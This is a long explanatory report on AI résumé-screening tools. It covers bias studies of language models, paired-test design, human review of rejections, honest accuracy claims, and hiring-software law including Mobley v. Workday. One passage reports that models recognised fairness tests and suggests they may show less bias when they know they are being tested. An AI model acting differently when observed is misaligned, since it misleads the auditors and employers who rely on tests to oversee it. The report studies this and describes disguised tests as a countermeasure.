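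Other studies have found similar preferences. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) reports that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. Gaebler's group suspects that the cause is post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour, partly to correct bias. Gao and colleagues suggest the same cause, but neither group tested it.

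### Why the findings for Black men differ

An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025) created about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and had five language models from 2023 and 2024 score them from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men, but most gave Black men lower scores than White men. They summarise the results in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

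GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than White men, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. These differences are small, but they can change whether an applicant near a cut-off passes. An and colleagues estimate that if an employer requires a score of 80, which about 35% of applicants reach, a Black man's chance of passing is 1.4 percentage points lower than a White man's, and a Black woman's is 1.7 points higher.

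Black women scored 0.16 points above White women, and Black men scored 0.30 below White men. With equal numbers of men and women, Black candidates would average only 0.07 points below White candidates, so a test that reports a single race gap would show little of either difference. Gao and colleagues publish one race gap per model, for men and women together, so some of the newer models could still disadvantage Black men.

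Averaging can't explain why An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women while Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men. The two studies used different résumés and instructions, and the model gave a score in one and a yes or no in the other, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible.

Changing only the question put to a model can change which group it favors. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested seven older models on 120 real résumés. Across all the models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, but most models recommended lower pay for women. Asking the models to explain their answers also made them 15 to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

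### Cues that remain when names are gone

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether removing names from résumés would be enough to prevent bias in Singapore. They generated a nameless résumé for each of 100 real job adverts, then made 40 versions of each with the same qualifications. To each version they added lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested the candidate was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, one version listed Mandarin and a robotics club, and another listed Tamil and a cricket team.

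Eighteen models compared each version of a résumé with the original. The added lines usually helped, but some groups more than others. In occupations that neither sex dominates, Chinese-associated versions won 65% of comparisons, Caucasian versions 61%, Malay versions 59% and Indian versions 58%, counting a tie as half a win. When the models scored each résumé separately, versions associated with Chinese men still ranked highest on average and those associated with Malay women lowest.

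A robotics club may be evidence of an applicant's skills, so Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison on four models, adding only the language line. The Chinese-associated version did best with all four. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 percentage points for a Mistral model to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini.

Whether this is bias depends on the job. The researchers excluded adverts that asked for a particular language, but an employer might still value Mandarin in a country where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese. If Mandarin isn't useful in the job, the model is rewarding a line that also reveals ethnicity. The employer should decide before the test whether the language is relevant and, if it isn't, remove that line along with the name.

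The added lines were deliberately stereotypical, so real résumés probably produce smaller gaps. Asking the models for a short explanation didn't reliably help. In the head-to-head comparisons, it narrowed the gap between groups for nine models and widened it for the other nine.

### How the job advert changes the scores

Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, varied the wording of job adverts. Six small models rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The candidate's profile gave their sex or race and almost nothing else.

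| Candidate | Competitive wording ("dominant", "decisive") | Cooperative wording ("supportive") |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Men | 6.85 | 7.11 |

The change for women was statistically significant, while the change for men could be due to chance. The two kinds of advert also had different job titles, but most of the change for women remained when the models were given only the descriptions.

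For race, Kitahara and Yamaguchi compared adverts that welcomed diversity with adverts that stressed "cultural fit" and tradition. Black candidates' average rating fell from 8.45 with the diversity adverts to 6.25 with the "cultural fit" adverts, while White candidates' fell from 7.16 to 6.16. They describe this as a penalty for non-White candidates, but White candidates had the lowest average with both kinds of advert, and Black candidates lost more because they started higher. One model, Mistral, did rate non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones for the "cultural fit" adverts.

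These scores are weak evidence of how much an advert would matter in real screening. The models were matching jobs to people rather than choosing among applicants, and they were given no qualifications, so their answers could depend only on the label and the advert. The study does give an employer a reason to run a paired test on several of its own adverts, since a screen might treat men and women alike for one advert and differently for another.

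### When the test affects the result

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) examined how much the design of a paired test matters. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications, made yes/no decisions and ranked four applicants at a time, with ties allowed. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Roy and colleagues likewise found little or no average effect of names.

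The models tied every set of four applications that differed only in the names. They also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may result from nearly identical texts rather than fairness. In Castleman and colleagues' study, by contrast, models often chose between equally qualified candidates. Hobbies and languages affected the models' output in Tan and colleagues' Singapore study, perhaps because the researchers added several cues at once and compared the result with a résumé that had none.

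When asked the purpose of requests with near-identical applications, the models described them as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. A model that recognizes a test might show less bias than it would in real hiring. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised other rankings by mixing stronger and weaker applications, with each race equally represented at each level of quality. The models described these requests as fairness tests only 2% of the time, and the rankings still showed no significant difference between groups.

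In the disguised rankings, being listed first gave candidates an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between groups was 0.049. The estimates are too imprecise to show that order matters more than race or sex. But an effect of order could look like racial bias if a test always lists White candidates first, and rotating the order prevents this.

The researchers also found that an apparent racial gap in their data came from how the test had assigned names to applications. When they reworded the instructions, Black-named applicants scored 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but the schedule for that part of the test had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. On the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

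*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested résumés with no name alongside résumés with Black, Hispanic and White names. It reports that one model, Gemini-fast, rated an underqualified candidate lower with a name from any of the three groups than with no name. Comparing only the three groups could miss this effect and make the model look fair.

### What a buyer can infer from one test

A clean result means little without the number of pairs. When the gap is small, its 95% margin of error is roughly

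margin = 1.96 × √(pairs with different answers) / all pairs

If a screen gives different answers in 5.8% of pairs, as GPT-3.5 did, a test with 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 4.7 percentage points and would usually miss a gap the size of GPT-3.5's. With 2,000 pairs, the margin is about one point. A vendor that reports "no significant bias" should therefore give the number of pairs and the number of disagreements in each direction. It should also report results separately for Black men, Black women and other combined groups.

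Even a large, clean test covers only the cues, instructions and answer format that the vendor used. A buyer whose screen scores résumés from 0 to 100 can't rely on a test of yes/no answers. The result also doesn't show that the screen finds qualified people, because a paired test doesn't measure whether it can tell a strong candidate from a weak one.

A failed test is a good reason not to use the screen until someone has found the cause, but the buyer should look at the size of the gap as well as its statistical significance. Gemma-4-31B's race gap was clearly significant in a test of 24,024 pairs, yet the impact ratio was about 0.99. The gap can't be converted directly into a number of wrongful rejections, because real applicants differ in far more than their names. But when the matched candidates are known to be qualified, every rejection in the test is wrongful, and the buyer can ask the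 vendor to explain it.

Either result applies only to the model that the vendor tested, so a vendor that changes its model needs to run the test again.

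## Comparing the screen with human recruiters and checking who reviews its rejections

A screen that fails a paired test, or misses a quarter of the qualified applicants, may still do less harm than the recruiters it replaces. They are usually in a hurry. Reading the applications for an average pymetrics position would take 40 hours at a minute each. Recruiters also disagree with one another and are influenced by applicants' names. Defenders of automated screens can fairly say that employers have no perfect judge to compare the software with.

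### How employers and recruiters do

The best evidence on discrimination by employers comes from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters. The economists sent fictitious applications for entry-level jobs, usually four pairs per job, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Bommasani and colleagues used data from this experiment as a baseline for systemic rejection.

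That is an impact ratio of 0.92, so these employers as a group would pass the four-fifths rule. The published gap is 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for other details of the applications, about the same as GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points. Comparisons with language models sometimes use 1.6 points for the employers instead of the published figure.

Individual companies differed widely from the average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues found that 23 of the 108 companies very probably discriminated against Black applicants. Men and women did equally well on average because the companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women. The same screen could therefore reduce discrimination at one company and increase it at another.

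Companies whose callbacks came from the same few phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruiting, had much smaller racial gaps. This supports standardising the process, though it is only a correlation. The results may reflect software as well as human judgment, because the applications went through company websites that may have filtered some of them. However, Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little with which outside company ran the website, so they think screening software is unlikely to explain the differences between employers.

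Recruiters at the same company can also treat the same application differently, like the strict and lenient ones in *Hiring as Exploration*. With a gap as wide as theirs, a strict recruiter might pass 50 of 1,000 applicants and a lenient one 75. Even if the lenient recruiter passed all 50 of the strict one's choices, the strict one would reject 25 of the 75 people the lenient one passed, or a third. The real disagreement is probably larger, since recruiters with the same pass rate can still choose different people.

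Software can remove some of this luck by applying one standard to everyone, but if many employers use the same screen, they may all reject the same applicants.

### Field experiments with AI interviews

Field experiments can test whether adding software improves hiring, but most recent ones tested AI interviews rather than résumé filters. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform whose software interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and rates their skills. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1.

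In the information test, every applicant had completed the AI interview, and the researchers randomly assigned each to a recruiter who saw the results or one who didn't. In the pipeline test, they randomly assigned applicants for a junior engineering job to a process with an AI interview or one without. In both tests, recruiters chose finalists for an interview with a hiring manager who did not know which group each finalist came from.

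| | Information test | Pipeline test |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the experiment | 1,108 | 34,493 |
| Finalists | 140 | 70 |
| Finalists who passed, without AI interview results | 29% | 34% |
| Finalists who passed, with AI interview results | 46% | 54% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 17.5 | 20 |
| 95% range for the difference | 1 to 34 | −3 to 43 |

The gains are large but uncertain. In the pipeline test, 19 of 35 finalists passed with the AI interview, compared with 12 of 35 without it. Chance could plausibly explain that difference. After adjusting for age, gender and résumé score, Aka and colleagues estimated the gain at 26 percentage points, which is statistically significant.

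Neither experiment compared software with unaided recruiters, because recruiters in every group also saw a score that the platform calculates by matching keywords in the résumé. In the pipeline test, the group without AI interviews had 8,957 applicants, far too many for a recruiter to read closely. The experiments therefore show that an interview adds useful information to a résumé and a keyword score. This is not evidence for a screen that uses only résumés, and if anything it suggests that such a screen overlooks capable people.

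### What happened to the people who were not chosen

The pipeline test's pass rates also don't reflect how many people dropped out. Three-quarters of those invited to the AI interview never completed it, and in practice recruiters ignored them. Of the 6,403 who did complete it, 287 (4.5%) met the platform's passing standard. If the other 19,133 would have passed at the same rate, the interview requirement removed about 860 people who would have met the standard, three times the number who passed.

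This is a rough estimate, because the people who dropped out might have done worse. But their résumé scores were only slightly lower, and Aka and colleagues found no significant link between dropping out and the predicted chance of passing after accounting for résumé score and background. They also cite *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with about 3,000 applicants. In that experiment, requiring a recorded interview that AI would assess cut the number who continued their applications by about 53%, and it especially deterred women and the most qualified applicants.

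The evidence is more favourable for people who completed the interview. An independent software developer read 60 transcripts and judged whether each candidate had shown any ability in three skills. The software agreed with the developer on 96.1% of the 180 judgments. In all seven disagreements, it credited a skill that the developer did not see, so it missed no skill that the developer found in this sample. The 96.1% figure is useful because the direction of the errors is also known, but it applies to ratings of single skills, not to decisions about whom to shortlist.

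Five months later, the researchers checked the LinkedIn profiles of 3,641 applicants for new jobs. In the group invited to the AI interview, 41% of those shortlisted had a new job, compared with 23% of everyone who passed the interview, 21% of those who failed it and 16% of those who never completed it. Aka and colleagues think completing the interview was partly a sign of how actively someone was looking for work.

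People who failed the AI interview found new jobs almost as often as people who passed. This doesn't establish whether the AI was right to fail them, because the new jobs could have been at any level and a profile doesn't show how well someone does the work. The experiments didn't measure job performance either.

### A larger trial that followed the people hired

For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants who had passed an initial screen to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision. The main comparison covers 53,660 of the 70,884 applications received, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment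 research.

Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a human, a relative difference of 12%. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to start and stay at least 30 days. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Jabarian and Henkel add in a 2026 version of the paper that the people hired were no less productive.

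These results suggest that human interviews led recruiters to reject people who would have done well. Recruiters decided whether each applicant was good enough rather than filling a fixed number of places, so a shortage of places doesn't explain the difference. For every 10,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about 103 more offers. Since the extra hires didn't lower retention or productivity, roughly that many suitable people would apparently have been rejected after a human interview.

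About 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to speak to an AI, and the voice agent had technical problems in 7% of cases. Recruiters also needed about twice as long to review an AI interview, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm. The trial can't show whether the initial screen was accurate, because the applicants that screen removed never entered the experiment.

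*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020), an earlier study by the economist Bo Cowgill, did test a résumé screen. Aka and colleagues report that the machine-learning screen selected better candidates than human reviewers did and raised interview rates for people with non-traditional backgrounds. This is the most direct support among these studies for using software to read résumés, but it isn't evidence of a low miss rate.

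### Whether reviewers disagree with the software

Employers who use a screen often say a human makes the final decision. Human review protects a wrongly rejected applicant only if someone opens her application and is willing to disagree with the software.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how willing people are to disagree with AI recommendations. Wilson and Caliskan also wrote the 2024 study of names. The 528 online participants with usable data had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants who rejected the fifth candidate therefore had to choose either two White candidates and one non-White candidate or the reverse.

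Participants first chose without advice and then saw simulated AI recommendations with different amounts of racial bias. The table shows results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring White candidates | Estimated chance that a participant favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
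| Moderately favouring White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favouring non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly and resisted the most extreme ones only slightly. The pattern for low-paid jobs was similar. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Taking an unconscious-association test before choosing seemed to shift some choices by about 13 points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result is weak evidence for bias training.

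The experiment may overstate how often a recruiter would go along with a wrongful rejection. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants who followed the software did not end up with a worse choice. A recruiter who sees an excellent résumé with a low score has a better reason to object. The participants were also online workers rather than professional recruiters. But hurried readers evidently make many mistakes without being led into them by software. Participants chose the clearly unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%), although the software never recommended that person.

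People don't always defer to software. Jabarian and Henkel cite studies in which people gave too little weight to AI predictions in radiology and fact-checking, and others in which judges often overrode AI recommendations. In their own trial, recruiters relied less on the interview score and more on a language test when an AI had conducted the interview. An employer therefore has to measure how much its own reviewers defer to the screen.

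A vendor's accuracy figure could make reviewers less careful, but Wilson and colleagues gave participants no such figure, so their experiment can't show whether it does. Participants who thought the recommendations were good tended to follow them more closely, but they gave that opinion after making their choices, so some may have praised the advice because they had taken it. Strongly biased recommendations also influenced people who called them poor. An employer could test the effect of a figure by telling a random half of its reviewers that the screen is "almost 100% accurate" and comparing how many planted mistakes each half catches.

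### Whether anyone opens the rejected applications

The ICO, the UK regulator that had audited makers of recruitment tools, later examined what employers' reviewers do in practice. On 31 March 2026, the ICO called on employers to review how they use automated decisions in an announcement titled *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process*. The report behind it, *Recruitment rewired*, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026.

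Most of these employers described their software as support for human decisions. They generally said that hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose by hand who would go forward. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the regulator "frequently saw evidence" that managers were unlikely to look at lower-scoring candidates' scores or answers.

The ICO describes a case in which software labels each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she reads the green candidates first, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. For a review to count, the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change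 it. Having people design or configure the scoring system beforehand isn't enough.

The ICO concludes that many employers using automated recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions. UK law allows this with safeguards, but an employer that wants to avoid the rules on such decisions needs meaningful human involvement for every candidate, including those with the lowest scores. The employers volunteered and the exercise was not an audit, so the findings can't be used to estimate a national percentage. They do show that an employer can sincerely say "our managers review all candidates" when managers don't review the people the screen rejects.

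Some employers say that no person reviews their rejections. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 Resume Builder figure that 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

### Three measures of human review

An employer can check its own process with records that most recruitment software could keep:

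- **Share opened.** Count how many rejected applications someone opened before the rejection took effect, and break the figure down by score. An overall share of 40% could mean that reviewers opened everything just below the cut-off and nothing further down.
- **Time spent.** Compare the time reviewers spend on rejected and passed applications. If a manager confirms 500 rejections in ten minutes, each one gets 1.2 seconds. Some quick decisions are sound, such as rejecting a driver without a licence, and an open window doesn't prove that anyone is reading.
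- **Share overturned.** Count how many of the software's rejections a reviewer reversed, both as a share of all rejections and as a share of those opened.

The share overturned is the easiest of the three to misread. The table compares Screen B, the invented screen that rejects 50 of 200 qualified applicants, with a better screen that rejects only two. The careful reviewer opens every rejection and recognises every qualified person, while the idle reviewer opens a random 2% of rejections.

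| | Screen B, careful reviewer | Screen B, idle reviewer | Better screen, careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications rejected by the software | 9,750 | 9,750 | 9,702 |
| Qualified people among them | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| Rejections opened | 9,750 | 195 | 9,702 |
| Rejections overturned | 50 | 1 on average | 2 |
| Share of all rejections overturned | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The last two columns look almost the same, although one describes a bad process and the other an excellent one. An employer that sees only the overturn rate could easily take the idle reviewer's 0.01% as proof that the screen rarely makes mistakes.

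Knowing how many rejections the reviewer opened helps, since one reversal among 195 is very different from two among 9,702. But the idle reviewer has a 36% chance of opening no qualified person's application. A reviewer who opened every application but approved whatever the software had decided would also have an overturn rate of zero, no matter how accurate the screen was.

To tell these cases apart, the employer needs to know how often the reviewer notices a mistake. It can take applications it knows are qualified, attach a low score and a rejection to each, and add them to her usual queue. If she reverses 15 of 20, her *catch rate* is about 75%. She has to see the software's decision, which a blind sample of rejections would hide, because this tests the reviewer rather than the screen.

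If she opens rejections at random, the employer can then estimate how many qualified people the screen rejected:

estimated wrongful rejections = correct reversals / (share of rejections opened × catch rate)

Suppose she opens 40% of Screen B's rejections and correctly reverses 15 real ones. The estimate is 15 / (0.4 × 0.75), or 50. But with only 20 planted applications, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The estimate will be too high if she starts with the best-scoring rejections, where qualified people are more common, or if the planted applications are harder to judge than real ones.

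A high overturn rate can mean that the screen is poor or that the reviewer is. Aka and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who overrode job test scores hired people who stayed for less time than those the test would have selected. An employer should therefore compare the interview results of applicants whose rejections reviewers overturned with those of applicants the screen passed, without telling the interviewers which group each applicant is in.

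## Stating an accuracy claim honestly and holding its maker to it

A seller could truthfully advertise the invented Screen B as "98.5% accurate", but would need a paragraph to tell buyers how many qualified people it rejects and from which groups.

### A model claim for Screen B

Suppose the seller tests the screen on 10,000 applications to one employer. Reviewers read all 250 that passed and find 150 qualified people. The screen rejected 4,875 people from each of two groups, X and Y, and the reviewers read a random 3,000 from each. They find 6 qualified people in Group X's sample and 25 in Group Y's. An honest claim could then read:

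> We tested Screen B, version 3, on all 10,000 applications for payroll clerk jobs at one employer from January to March 2026. We fixed the cut-off before the test. Two payroll managers who could not see the scores used the employer's written standard to judge who was qualified. About 2% of applicants were qualified. The screen passed about 75% of them (95% range: 70 to 79%). Of the 250 people it passed, 60% were qualified. It rejected about 10% of qualified people in Group X (6 to 16%) and 40% in Group Y (35 to 46%). We have not found the cause of this difference. We counted applications the software could not read as rejections. We did not test other jobs, differences by age or disability, or how well the people hired did the work.

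The miss rates are given as ranges because the reviewers read only a sample of the rejections. Each rejection they read represents 4,875 / 3,000, or 1.625, rejections, so the 25 qualified people found in Group Y's sample suggest about 41 among all its rejections. Any total from 32 to 52 could reasonably have produced that result. Since 60 qualified people from Group Y passed, its miss rate is between 32 / 92 and 52 / 112, or 35% and 46%. Precision has no sampling range because the reviewers read every application that passed, though it would vary with the next pool of applicants.

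| What a buyer may ask | "98.5% accurate" | The model claim |
|---|---|---|
| What share of qualified applicants does it reject? | Up to 75%, if 2% are qualified | About 25% |
| What share of the people it passes are qualified? | Unknown | 60% |
| Does it treat qualified people in both groups alike? | Unknown | No |
| Which job and applicants does the figure describe? | Unknown | Payroll clerks at one employer in early 2026 |
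| Do people with high scores do the job well? | Unknown | Not tested |

Reading 6,250 applications at five minutes each would take about 520 hours. A seller that can't spend that much time can read fewer and publish the wider ranges that result. For an advertisement, a seller can also shorten the claim to "Finds about 75 of every 100 qualified applicants in our 2026 payroll test; group results inside".

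Stating what nobody has tested is normal in a *model card*, a short standard description of a model's purpose, tests and limits. *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024), from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, describes three hiring tests sold by the consultancy Aon. The card for gridChallenge, a cognitive ability test, records that it is unknown whether Aon or its customers have analysed the test's effects on disabled people or on combined groups such as Black women.

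A seller that publishes a 40% miss rate for one group may lose customers to a rival that says only that its screen is "98.5% accurate". Few sellers are therefore likely to publish miss rates by group unless buyers demand it or the law requires it.

### Claims that need evidence

US law already requires sellers to have evidence for the accuracy figures they advertise. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, announced a settlement with Workado, a seller of software for detecting AI-written text. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude.

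The FTC alleged that Workado's model had been trained or tuned only to classify academic writing. National Law Review quotes the agency as saying that the model was 53% accurate on general-purpose content in independent testing, no better than a coin toss. Workado settled, so no court ruled on these allegations.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025. Under the order, Workado must stop advertising its detectors' accuracy unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" that they are as accurate as claimed. The order binds only Workado, but the ban on deceptive claims also covers companies that sell hiring software. A seller that tested a screen on software engineers and advertised the result for every occupation would make a similar mistake.

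The case doesn't settle whether a seller may advertise a true but uninformative percentage. The FTC objected that Workado's 98% was unsupported, whereas Screen B's seller has good evidence for its 98.5%. In principle, a true statement can still be deceptive if it misleads a reasonable buyer about something important. An employer could argue that it took "98.5% accurate" to mean that the screen rarely rejects qualified people.

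Claims about fairness raise the same issue. In May 2024 the ACLU asked the FTC to investigate Aon. The ACLU's *In re Aon Consulting FTC Act complaint* (2024) alleges that Aon deceptively marketed three products that discriminate by disability or race: the personality test ADEPT-15, the video interview tool vidAssess, and gridChallenge. The ACLU objects to Aon's claims that the tests are "bias-free" and can "improve diversity".

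Legal Dive reports that, according to the complaint, Aon's own study of gridChallenge found lower average scores for Asian, Black, Hispanic and multiracial people than for White people, with the largest gap for Black test-takers.

Whether a gap in average scores disproves a claim of "no adverse impact" depends on the cut-off. Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and Group Y's average is half a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that passes 50% of Group X would pass 31% of Group Y, an impact ratio of 0.62. A cut-off that passes 95% of Group X would pass 87% of Group Y, a ratio of 0.92. A seller therefore can't promise "no adverse impact" without knowing where each customer will set the cut-off and who will apply.

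The complaint contains the ACLU's allegations, not the FTC's findings, and the FTC doesn't have to act on it.

### What the EU will require sellers to declare

The EU's AI Act goes further than US advertising law because it will require sellers to state an accuracy level even if they would rather not. Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is high-risk under the Act. Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could change the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups.

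These duties will apply to hiring software from 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, but many guides still give the original date.

The Act doesn't specify which metrics a provider must declare. Screen B's provider could declare 98.5% accuracy and omit recall, although the duty to describe results for particular groups would make it harder to hide Group Y's miss rate. The instructions go to the employer, so a rejected applicant may never see them. An employer can ask for recall and precision in its contract without waiting for 2027.

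### What New York City's audits publish

New York City regulates outcomes instead of advertising. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists three conditions for using such a tool: a bias audit within the past year, public information about the audit, and notice from the employer to candidates.

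The published summary gives the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each category of sex, race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If a tool produces scores rather than decisions, the auditor reports how often each group scores above the median.

That median can be far from the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose 5,000 people from each of two groups apply, and half of each group score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 250, and 175 of them come from Group X and 75 from Group Y, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

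The summary omits recall because the law defines a bias audit as a test for disparate impact, meaning unequal effects on different groups. An auditor can run that test without knowing who was qualified. Screen B's audit would report an impact ratio of 1.0 and omit the miss rates of 10% and 40%.

These audits also can't show whether the scores make sense. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English competency. A tool that gave everyone that score would have a perfect impact ratio.

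New York City's law doesn't set a minimum ratio. The official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), says the law requires no particular action after a poor result, though other discrimination laws still apply.

Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. An employer decides for itself whether its software influences decisions enough to be covered by the law, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell a violation from an exemption. The study's term for this is "null compliance". Nearly all the posted audits had impact ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have chosen not to post theirs.

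The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one. Some of those 17 may not be actual violations.

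Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city handled complaints inconsistently and did little to look for violations itself. The city has agreed to most of the recommendations. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. These penalties will deter few employers if the city rarely finds a violation.

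### State laws and the federal retreat

Other states put more of the responsibility on employers. Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in recruitment if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and employers must tell people that they use it.

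California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025. They allow a court to consider whether a company tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and how the company responded to the results, so a careful audit can help an employer's defense and the lack of one can hurt it. SB 947, a California bill sent to the governor in September 2026, covers dismissal and discipline rather than hiring.

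Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on AI in important decisions, including hiring, but postponed it and has since replaced it with SB 26-189. Neither the California rules nor the Illinois law requires a seller to publish a miss rate.

The federal government has gone in the opposite direction. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and the EEOC then moved to close its pending disparate-impact charges. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion against the EEOC's guidelines.

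Despite the retreat, applicants can still sue over disparate impact because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. They can also use state law, and the federal government can still pursue intentional discrimination. Consumer Reports mentions a tutoring company that settled an EEOC suit over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An explicit age limit like that is much easier to prove than a pattern in a model's scores.

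### *Mobley v. Workday*: what the applicants allege

The most closely watched US case on hiring software tests whether the software's maker, as well as the employers that use it, can be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected every time.

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) gives two examples from his complaint. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard also rejected him for a job whose requirements allegedly mirrored those of the contract work he was already doing there.

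The night-time rejection suggests that nobody read the application, but a simple rule set by the employer could have rejected it just as quickly as Workday's AI. The string of rejections alone also can't show that age, race or disability caused them. If every application had the 8% chance of an offer that Workday's 2024 totals roughly imply, someone who applied 100 times would get no offers far less than one time in a thousand, but the chance varies a great deal between jobs and applicants.

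Workday denies the claims. It told Reuters that its technology looks only at job qualifications and makes no hiring decisions (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

### What the court has decided

No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. The rulings so far have mostly been about which claims may continue. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case at the start, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim.

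Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the suit in January 2024 but let Mobley revise it. Proskauer reports that Mobley had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency. He then added the argument that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in July 2024 Lin allowed the case to continue on that basis.

Her reasoning depended on what the software allegedly does. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because the employer chose the rule. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly take part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Lin also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. She concluded that without liability for agents, apparently nobody could be held responsible for intentional discrimination,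 because the employers wouldn't know about it.

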